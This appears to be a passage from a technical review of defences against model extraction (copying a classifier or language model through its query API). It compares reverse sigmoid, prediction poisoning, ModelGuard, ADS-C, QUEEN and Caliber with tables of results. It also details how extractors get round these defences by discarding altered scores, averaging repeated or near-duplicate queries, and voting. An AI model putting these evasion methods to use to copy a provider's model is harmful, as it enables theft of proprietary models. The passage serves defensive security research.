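| CIFAR-100 | 74.53% | 52.27% | 22.12% | 68.71% | 65.85% |
| Flowers-17 | 88.75% | 64.12% | 27.06% | 67.05% | 60.48% |

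MeCo reduced the accuracy of DFME's copies by 23 points on average, but reduced the accuracy of DFMS's copies by only three. DFMS's copies still lost 8.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.6 on Flowers-17, so Mei and colleagues overstate the result when they say that DFMS evades the defence perfectly. They also don't report how accurate the original models were with MeCo in place, so the copies may have lost some accuracy because the originals did.

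A likely reason for the difference is that random changes to the input affect the scores far more than the small changes DFME tries to measure. Suppose the randomness makes a score vary by 0.2 between answers, and the extractor moves an image by a distance of 0.001, which changes the true score by 0.001. The difference between two answers then has a typical error of 0.28, about 280 times the true change.

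If the provider averaged 1,000 noisy copies, that error would shrink to about 0.009, only nine times the true change. Using one noisy run per query may therefore hinder this kind of attack more than averaging does, but it also makes answers less reliable for everyone.

DFME and DFMS also differ in whether they receive scores or labels, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the effect comes from DFME's use of small changes. A fairer test would compare an attack that depends on such changes with one that doesn't, with both receiving the same kind of answer.

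### Around one input, or across all of them

In experiments, neighbourhood averaging works best against attacks that need nearby inputs to get different answers, and worst against attacks that collect labels from across the input space.

The earlier example of a class boundary that weaves up to 0.1 to either side of a straight line shows why. Suppose the boundary crosses a square with sides of length 10. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 makes it almost straight, which changes the label on about 0.6% of the square. An extractor who spreads 1,000 queries evenly over the square would see about six labels change, and all six would correctly describe the smoothed model. But someone trying to follow the original boundary's bends around a single point would lose almost all the information they need.

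None of these experiments tests whether averaging stops an attacker from recovering weights from the kinks in a network's output, an attack that also depends on fine local detail. The two tests of averaging against copying don't cover a provider that returns averaged scores or vote shares, which could help an extractor more than labels do.

The experiments also cover a narrow range of attackers. Jin and colleagues used one extraction method, and neither paper reports an attacker who adapts to the averaging, for example by training a copy that is smoothed with the same σ. Researchers have also studied defences that alter the input less than defences that alter the answer. The 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues lists four papers on the first kind and ten on the second.

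## Do altered scores protect better than withheld or averaged ones?

A provider can also keep returning scores but alter them to mislead anyone who trains a copy on them. Many of these defences never change the top label, so the model's accuracy stays the same. However, an extractor who knows this can discard the altered scores and train on the labels alone. Against such an extractor, these defences can at best match top-1 truncation without scores.

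Lee and colleagues made this argument in 2018, when they proposed one of the earliest such defences. They wanted to leave the extractor with no better option than training on labels, which they expected to be slow. On handwritten digits, a copy trained on scores agreed with the original on 97% of test images when the extractor sent 300 images. A copy trained on labels needed 19,200 images to reach 96%.

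### Recovering the true scores

Lee and colleagues' defence, called reverse sigmoid, replaces each score yⱼ with

α · (yⱼ − β · (s(γ · s⁻¹(yⱼ)) − ½)),

where s(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), s⁻¹ is its inverse, β and γ control the distortion, and α makes the results sum to one. With β = 1.2 and γ = 0.2, the cat example changes from (0.867, 0.117, 0.016) to about (0.61, 0.19, 0.20). The label is still "cat", but "fox" now ranks above "dog". An extractor can't simply run the formula backwards, because two different true scores can produce the same altered score. Lee and colleagues calculate that an answer with K classes could have up to 2^K possible originals.

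In 2020, Orekondy and colleagues proposed prediction poisoning, which alters scores to misdirect the training of a copied model. Each training step moves the copy's weights in a direction that depends on the scores. The method chooses altered scores that turn this direction as far as possible from the one the true scores would give.

*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested both defences against extractors who know how the provider alters the scores, and proposed two more. ModelGuard-W returns the scores that should most harm an extractor who treats them as unaltered, while ModelGuard-S replaces many different score vectors with the same one. In the main tests, none of the four defences could change the top label, and the absolute changes to an answer's scores could total at most about 1.

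The table shows the accuracy of copies of a classifier that recognises 200 bird species (the CUB200 data set). The original classifier is 82.19% accurate. The extractor sent it 50,000 unrelated photographs and handled the answers in one of four ways.

| Defence | Trusts the scores | Keeps only the labels | Trained recovery | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.1% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
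| Reverse sigmoid | 57.7% | 49.1% | 61.4% | 71.4% |
| Prediction poisoning | 49.9% | 49.1% | 60.9% | 71.2% |
| ModelGuard-W | 32.1% | 49.1% | 23.1% | 67.7% |
| ModelGuard-S | 53.0% | 49.1% | 45.5% | 55.6% |

ModelGuard-W looks very strong if the extractor trusts the altered scores, but discarding them raises the copy's accuracy from 32.1% to 49.1%. Reverse sigmoid and prediction poisoning protect less than top-1 truncation, because their altered scores still contain enough information that an extractor does better by repairing them than by discarding them.

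In the trained recovery, the extractor uses examples from its own small models to train a network to turn altered scores back into true ones. For the lookup table, the extractor generates many possible score vectors, applies the defence to each and averages those that produce the answer received. The lookup results probably overstate the extractor's success, because Tang and colleagues kept the table small by generating candidates close to each true answer, which a real extractor wouldn't know. The trained recovery doesn't have this advantage, and it still beat labels by about 12 points against both older defences.

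ModelGuard-S resists recovery because it discards information. For each top label, the provider keeps a list of score vectors. It answers a new query with the first vector on the list within the permitted distance of the true scores. If there is none, it returns the true scores and adds them to the list. If the permitted distance is 0.5 and the list contains only (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a query with true scores of (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) gets the stored vector, because the absolute differences sum to 0.4. An extractor who sees that answer can't tell which of the nearby vectors was the true one, and can do no better on average than guess their mean.

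The next table gives the best copy that any of the tested attacks produced under each defence.

| Defence | Caltech256 | CUB200 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 71.3% | 66.0% | 87.9% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 82.8% | 71.4% | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| Prediction poisoning | 82.8% | 71.2% | 65.3% | 87.2% |
| Scores rounded to one decimal | 81.8% | 66.3% | 64.8% | 87.4% |
| ModelGuard-S | 75.2% | 55.6% | 59.7% | 85.4% |
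| Top label only | 75.8% | 53.3% | 61.2% | 86.2% |

Withholding the scores worked about as well as the best way of altering them. Withholding also made much more difference for 200 bird species than for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, where no defence reduced the extractor's performance by more than three points.

ModelGuard-S has the advantage of still giving customers usable scores. Tang and colleagues tested how well customers could use the top score to spot images unlike the classifier's training data, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Labels alone gave 0.5. ModelGuard-S gave at least 0.8 when the changes to an answer's scores summed to no more than 0.75, and in most cases at least 0.7 when the limit was 1.5. A provider might therefore choose altered scores over bare labels, because they are more useful to customers and give similar protection.

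### An extractor can average too

ModelGuard-S seems to protect slightly better than returning only the top label on three of the four data sets. This should be impossible, because ModelGuard-S never changes that label. An attack that averages over a neighbourhood, as a provider does in randomised smoothing, explains the result.

In the Smoothing Attack, the extractor sends several slightly shifted, rotated or stretched versions of each photograph and trains the copy on the average answer. If the provider returns only labels, the average is the share of versions that received each label, which shows which classes the classifier confuses.

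On CIFAR-100, averaging raised the accuracy of a copy trained on labels from 55.5% to 61.2%, closing more than half of the gap to the 66.0% reached with full scores. On the bird species, it closed only about a fifth of the gap. When the provider returned full scores, averaging didn't help on CIFAR-100 and lowered accuracy by five points on the birds.

The Smoothing Attack produced the best copies under top-1 truncation on all four data sets. When Tang and colleagues ran it against ModelGuard-S, they averaged the altered scores. They didn't test an extractor who discards those scores and averages the labels instead. ModelGuard-S leaves every label unchanged, so that extractor would get the same labels as under truncation and could train the same copies. The small lead of ModelGuard-S is therefore due to the omission of this test.

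The same experiments include an attack called S4L, which also uses altered images but doesn't average over them. The copy is also trained to recognise how far an image has been rotated, to help it learn useful features without more answers from the provider. When the provider returned only labels, S4L made almost no difference on three data sets and reduced accuracy on the bird images.

### ADS-C

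*ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) adapts antidistillation sampling from language models to classifiers. The provider trains a small stand-in for the extractor's copy and uses it to estimate, for each query and class, whether a higher score would make the copy worse. It then raises the scores that would harm the copy most. Without a limit, this often changes the top label, so ADS-C stops just before another class would overtake the original top class.

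For example, take the logits 4, 2 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "fox", and suppose each unit of strength adds 1 to "dog" and 5 to "fox". ADS-C keeps "cat" ahead by at least 0.05, so the strength can't exceed 3.95/5 = 0.79. At that strength, the logits become 4, 2.79 and 3.95, and the scores 0.44, 0.13 and 0.42. The label is still "cat", but the score for "fox" has risen from 0.016 to almost the same as the score for "cat".

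The table shows what happened to copies at the strongest setting.

| | Original | Copy, true scores | Copy, ADS-C scores | Copy, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 71.2% | 47.3% | 30.0% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.4% | 51.8% | 81.6% |

Altered scores badly harm an extractor who trains on them, but an extractor who discards them and uses only the labels is unaffected. Ullah and Khojasteh acknowledge this and describe the result as reversing the incentive to train on scores.

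In this test, the true scores helped the extractor no more than labels did. The classifiers were extremely confident, with a median top score above 0.99999 on CIFAR-10, and the extractor trained on the scores without softening them. Softening the CIFAR-100 scores with a temperature of 4 raised the copy's accuracy by 4.7 points, but softening didn't help on CIFAR-10. An extractor who receives precise scores can soften them without the provider's help, so on CIFAR-100 ADS-C may keep a careful extractor from gaining about five points of accuracy. Top-1 truncation would have the same effect.

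Ullah and Khojasteh describe the loss to customers as "exactly zero", but they consider only the top label. In the cat example, a customer who reviews every case scored below 0.6 would now review a photograph that the model had originally scored at 0.87. They acknowledge that customers who rely on the full set of scores are worse off.

### Changing some of the labels

A provider can hinder an extractor who uses only labels by returning some wrong labels, but customers may receive them too. Ullah and Khojasteh suggest comparing how much accuracy the copy loses with how much the provider's own answers lose. If the copy loses no more, the provider could have got the same result by offering a worse model.

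One variant of ADS-C ignores the limit that keeps labels from changing on a random tenth of inputs, and it lowers the copy's accuracy slightly more than the provider's. On CIFAR-100, the provider lost 6.4 points of accuracy and the label-only copy fell from 47.0% to 38.5%, or about 1.35 points for each point the provider lost. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was 1.07. When the variant ignored the limit on half of the inputs, the ratios fell to 0.89 on CIFAR-100 and 0.99 on CIFAR-10.

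In BDPL, a defence published in 2019, Zheng and colleagues add noise only near a class boundary. This targets an extractor who searches for the boundary by bisection, since one wrong label can misdirect the search. But if the provider flips 30% of these labels, drawing fresh noise for each query, an extractor who sends every input 25 times and takes a majority vote will be wrong less than 2% of the time. The noise should also have little effect on an extractor who spreads queries widely, because most of them fall away from the boundary. The wrong labels mostly affect customers with borderline cases.

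*QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) makes the response depend on a customer's earlier queries. The provider tracks how much of the central region of each class those queries have covered. Past a threshold, it returns scores meant to reverse the copy's training. Suppose the original model gives "cat" 0.8 and the copy gives it 0.6. The slope of the training loss is the copy's score minus the target, or −0.2, so training would raise the copy's score. If the provider instead returns 2 × 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4, the slope becomes +0.2 and training lowers the score by the same amount. If "dog" is the only other class, this also changes the answer from "cat" to "dog".

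The provider can't see the copy, so it has to estimate the 0.6 from stand-in models. It also has to recognise which queries come from the same extractor, even when they are spread over several accounts.

### Noise for suspicious accounts

*Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits the defence to accounts that a separate detector flags as suspicious, so other customers receive unaltered answers. For flagged accounts, the provider adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each logit, which disturbs the scores and changes some labels.

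The same amount of noise affects different models differently, so they measure its intensity as

v = σ² / S²,

where S is the median gap between the top two logits. With two classes, a gap equal to S and v = 1, the noise reverses the order about 24% of the time. The provider chooses how much accuracy a flagged account should keep, and a curve fitted to that model gives the required σ. Across 25 combinations of image classifiers and data sets, the resulting accuracy missed its target by 1.1% on average.

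To test extraction, Wang and colleagues sent 25,000 new images to a CIFAR-100 classifier and trained three kinds of copy on its noisy scores.

| Share of accuracy kept | Provider's answers | ResNet-56 copy | ResNet-110 copy | VGG-16 copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.0% | 59.7% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| 95% | 60.7% | 57.8% | 59.5% | 60.2% |
| 85% | 54.3% | 54.2% | 55.1% | 56.3% |
| 75% | 47.2% | 49.3% | 50.2% | 51.5% |

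At the strongest setting, the provider's answers lost 16.8 points of accuracy, while the copies lost 8.6 to 10.8. All three copies ended up more accurate than the answers they were trained on. Independent errors on different images partly cancel during training, so a copy can recover some of the lost accuracy without repeating any query.

This is a bad trade, by Ullah and Khojasteh's test, for any customer who receives the noise. Caliber makes sense only if the detector flags extractors much more often than honest customers. Earlier sections showed that this is difficult when an extractor sends ordinary queries.

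Caliber had a clearer effect on language models answering multiple-choice questions. Copies built from three smaller models gained 7.0, 3.1 and 3.6 points when trained on the provider's true scores for 12,042 questions. With Caliber applied so that the provider's answers kept 75% of their accuracy, the changes were 2.3, −0.4 and −1.3 points, so two of the three copies scored lower than before training. The smaller models could already answer much of the material, and the evaluation used only 2,000 questions, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

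### The price of removing the noise

An extractor who repeats a query can average the noisy logits. With fresh noise each time, the mean of M answers has a noise intensity of v/M. Wang and colleagues proved that no other way of combining the answers has a smaller worst-case error. Reducing the intensity from v to a usable level v_use therefore takes at least

M ≥ v / v_use

queries per input. If v is 1 and the extractor can tolerate 0.1, each input needs at least ten queries. Cleaning the answers for 50,000 images in this way would take 500,000 queries.

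In the experiment, copies reached 50.0% accuracy with one query per image, 56.9% with four and 60.4% with sixteen, close to the 60.5% reached without a defence. When the provider instead derived the noise from the input, all sixteen answers were identical, and the copy stayed at 50.3%.

Noise fixed by the input protects only against exact repeats of a query. As with smoothing, an extractor can get fresh noise by sending near-duplicates. Wang and colleagues say this takes strictly more effort than repetition, but they didn't measure that effort, which could be very small for images.

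The formula also does not give the number of queries that extraction takes, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Their proof covers recovering the logits for one input, whereas an extractor trains on many inputs and does not need an exact answer for any of them. They leave the minimum number of queries for extraction as an open problem.

Averaging out noise takes many more queries when the provider also truncates its output. Wang and colleagues again used noise to lower the provider's accuracy to about 47%, but this time returned only labels. Without noise, labels produced a copy with 60.5% accuracy. With noise, one query per image gave 44.9%, and a majority vote over 64 queries per image gave 56.0%, slightly less than four queries gave when the provider returned noisy scores. When the leading classes have similar scores, a vote recovers the correct label slowly because it ignores the size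 of the differences between scores, which averaging uses.

### Independent and dependent errors

Varun Chandrasekaran and colleagues claimed in *Exploring Connections between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2020) that extraction is inevitable. The claim is easiest to justify if the provider's errors are independent, each answer is right more than half the time, and the extractor can make enough queries. A majority vote over repeated answers then removes the errors. If 30% of labels are wrong, 25 repeats bring the error below 2%, but if 49% are wrong, it takes about 10,000. Customers would hardly pay for labels that are wrong that often, though, so a useful service can't protect itself this way.

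Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) drop the assumption of independence. Their theory, Model Privacy, describes how fast a copy's error falls as the number of queries n grows. Their main results assume that extractors and honest customers draw queries independently from the same distribution, and that every part of a bounded input range has some chance of being queried.

The lender from an earlier section, which approves every application with an index above 0.374, shows the difference. Suppose applications are spread evenly over the scale and the lender is willing to get 2.6% of them wrong. If it flips 2.6% of labels at random, an extractor with enough queries still finds the cut-off at 0.374. If it instead moves the cut-off to 0.400, it wrongly rejects the 2.6% of applications between the two values, and the extractor's copy ends up with a cut-off of 0.400 however many queries it makes.

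Wang, Yang and Ding prove the general version for linear classifiers that return labels. With random flips, the copy's error still falls in proportion to 1/n, as it would with no defence. A constant shift keeps the error at about the share of labels that the provider changes.

But a copy with a cut-off of 0.400 matches the lender's service perfectly, just as a good copy of a smoothed model matches what customers see. The copy is a failure under the theory because success is defined as matching the original model.

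For numerical predictions, they also consider noise that is correlated over long stretches of queries. If the correlation between answers k queries apart falls off as k^(−γ), with γ between 0 and 1, then averaging n answers reduces the noise variance roughly in proportion to n^(−γ) instead of 1/n. With γ = 0.5, 10,000 answers reduce the variance by a factor of about 100 instead of 10,000, so the extractor's copy still improves, but more slowly.

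In a simulation with a quadratic model, a defence called Order Disguise was the only one tested that gave the copy a larger error than the provider's own answers. It works against an extractor who fits polynomials and uses a statistical criterion to choose their degree. The provider adds errors that look like a polynomial of higher degree, so the extractor chooses a curve that is too complicated and predicts badly on new inputs.

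To use Order Disguise, the provider has to know the extractor's method and see all the queries before answering any of them. Wang, Yang and Ding prove that if the extractor just averages the answers to the nearest queries, no defence can keep the copy's error above a constant multiple of the error in the answers. An extractor who suspects a trap could therefore switch to this simpler method and avoid most of the extra error.

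Their most realistic experiment uses a language model that detects hate speech, trained on about 160,000 comments. Without a defence, 1,000 queries were enough to train a copy with 85% accuracy. Neither randomly shuffling some scores nor Lee and colleagues' defence hindered the extractor much. Shifting the logarithm of the scores by a constant amount, always towards the most common class among the queries, worked much better. The copy then labelled nearly everything the same way, so its F1 score, which combines how many toxic comments it finds with how often its warnings are right, fell close to zero.

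The shift can also mislead customers. Lowering the log-odds by 2 turns a toxicity score of 0.70 into 0.24, so the service would pass that comment as normal. Because the shift is the same for every comment, an extractor who has some correctly labelled comments could estimate it and subtract it from all the answers before training. The experiment didn't test this.
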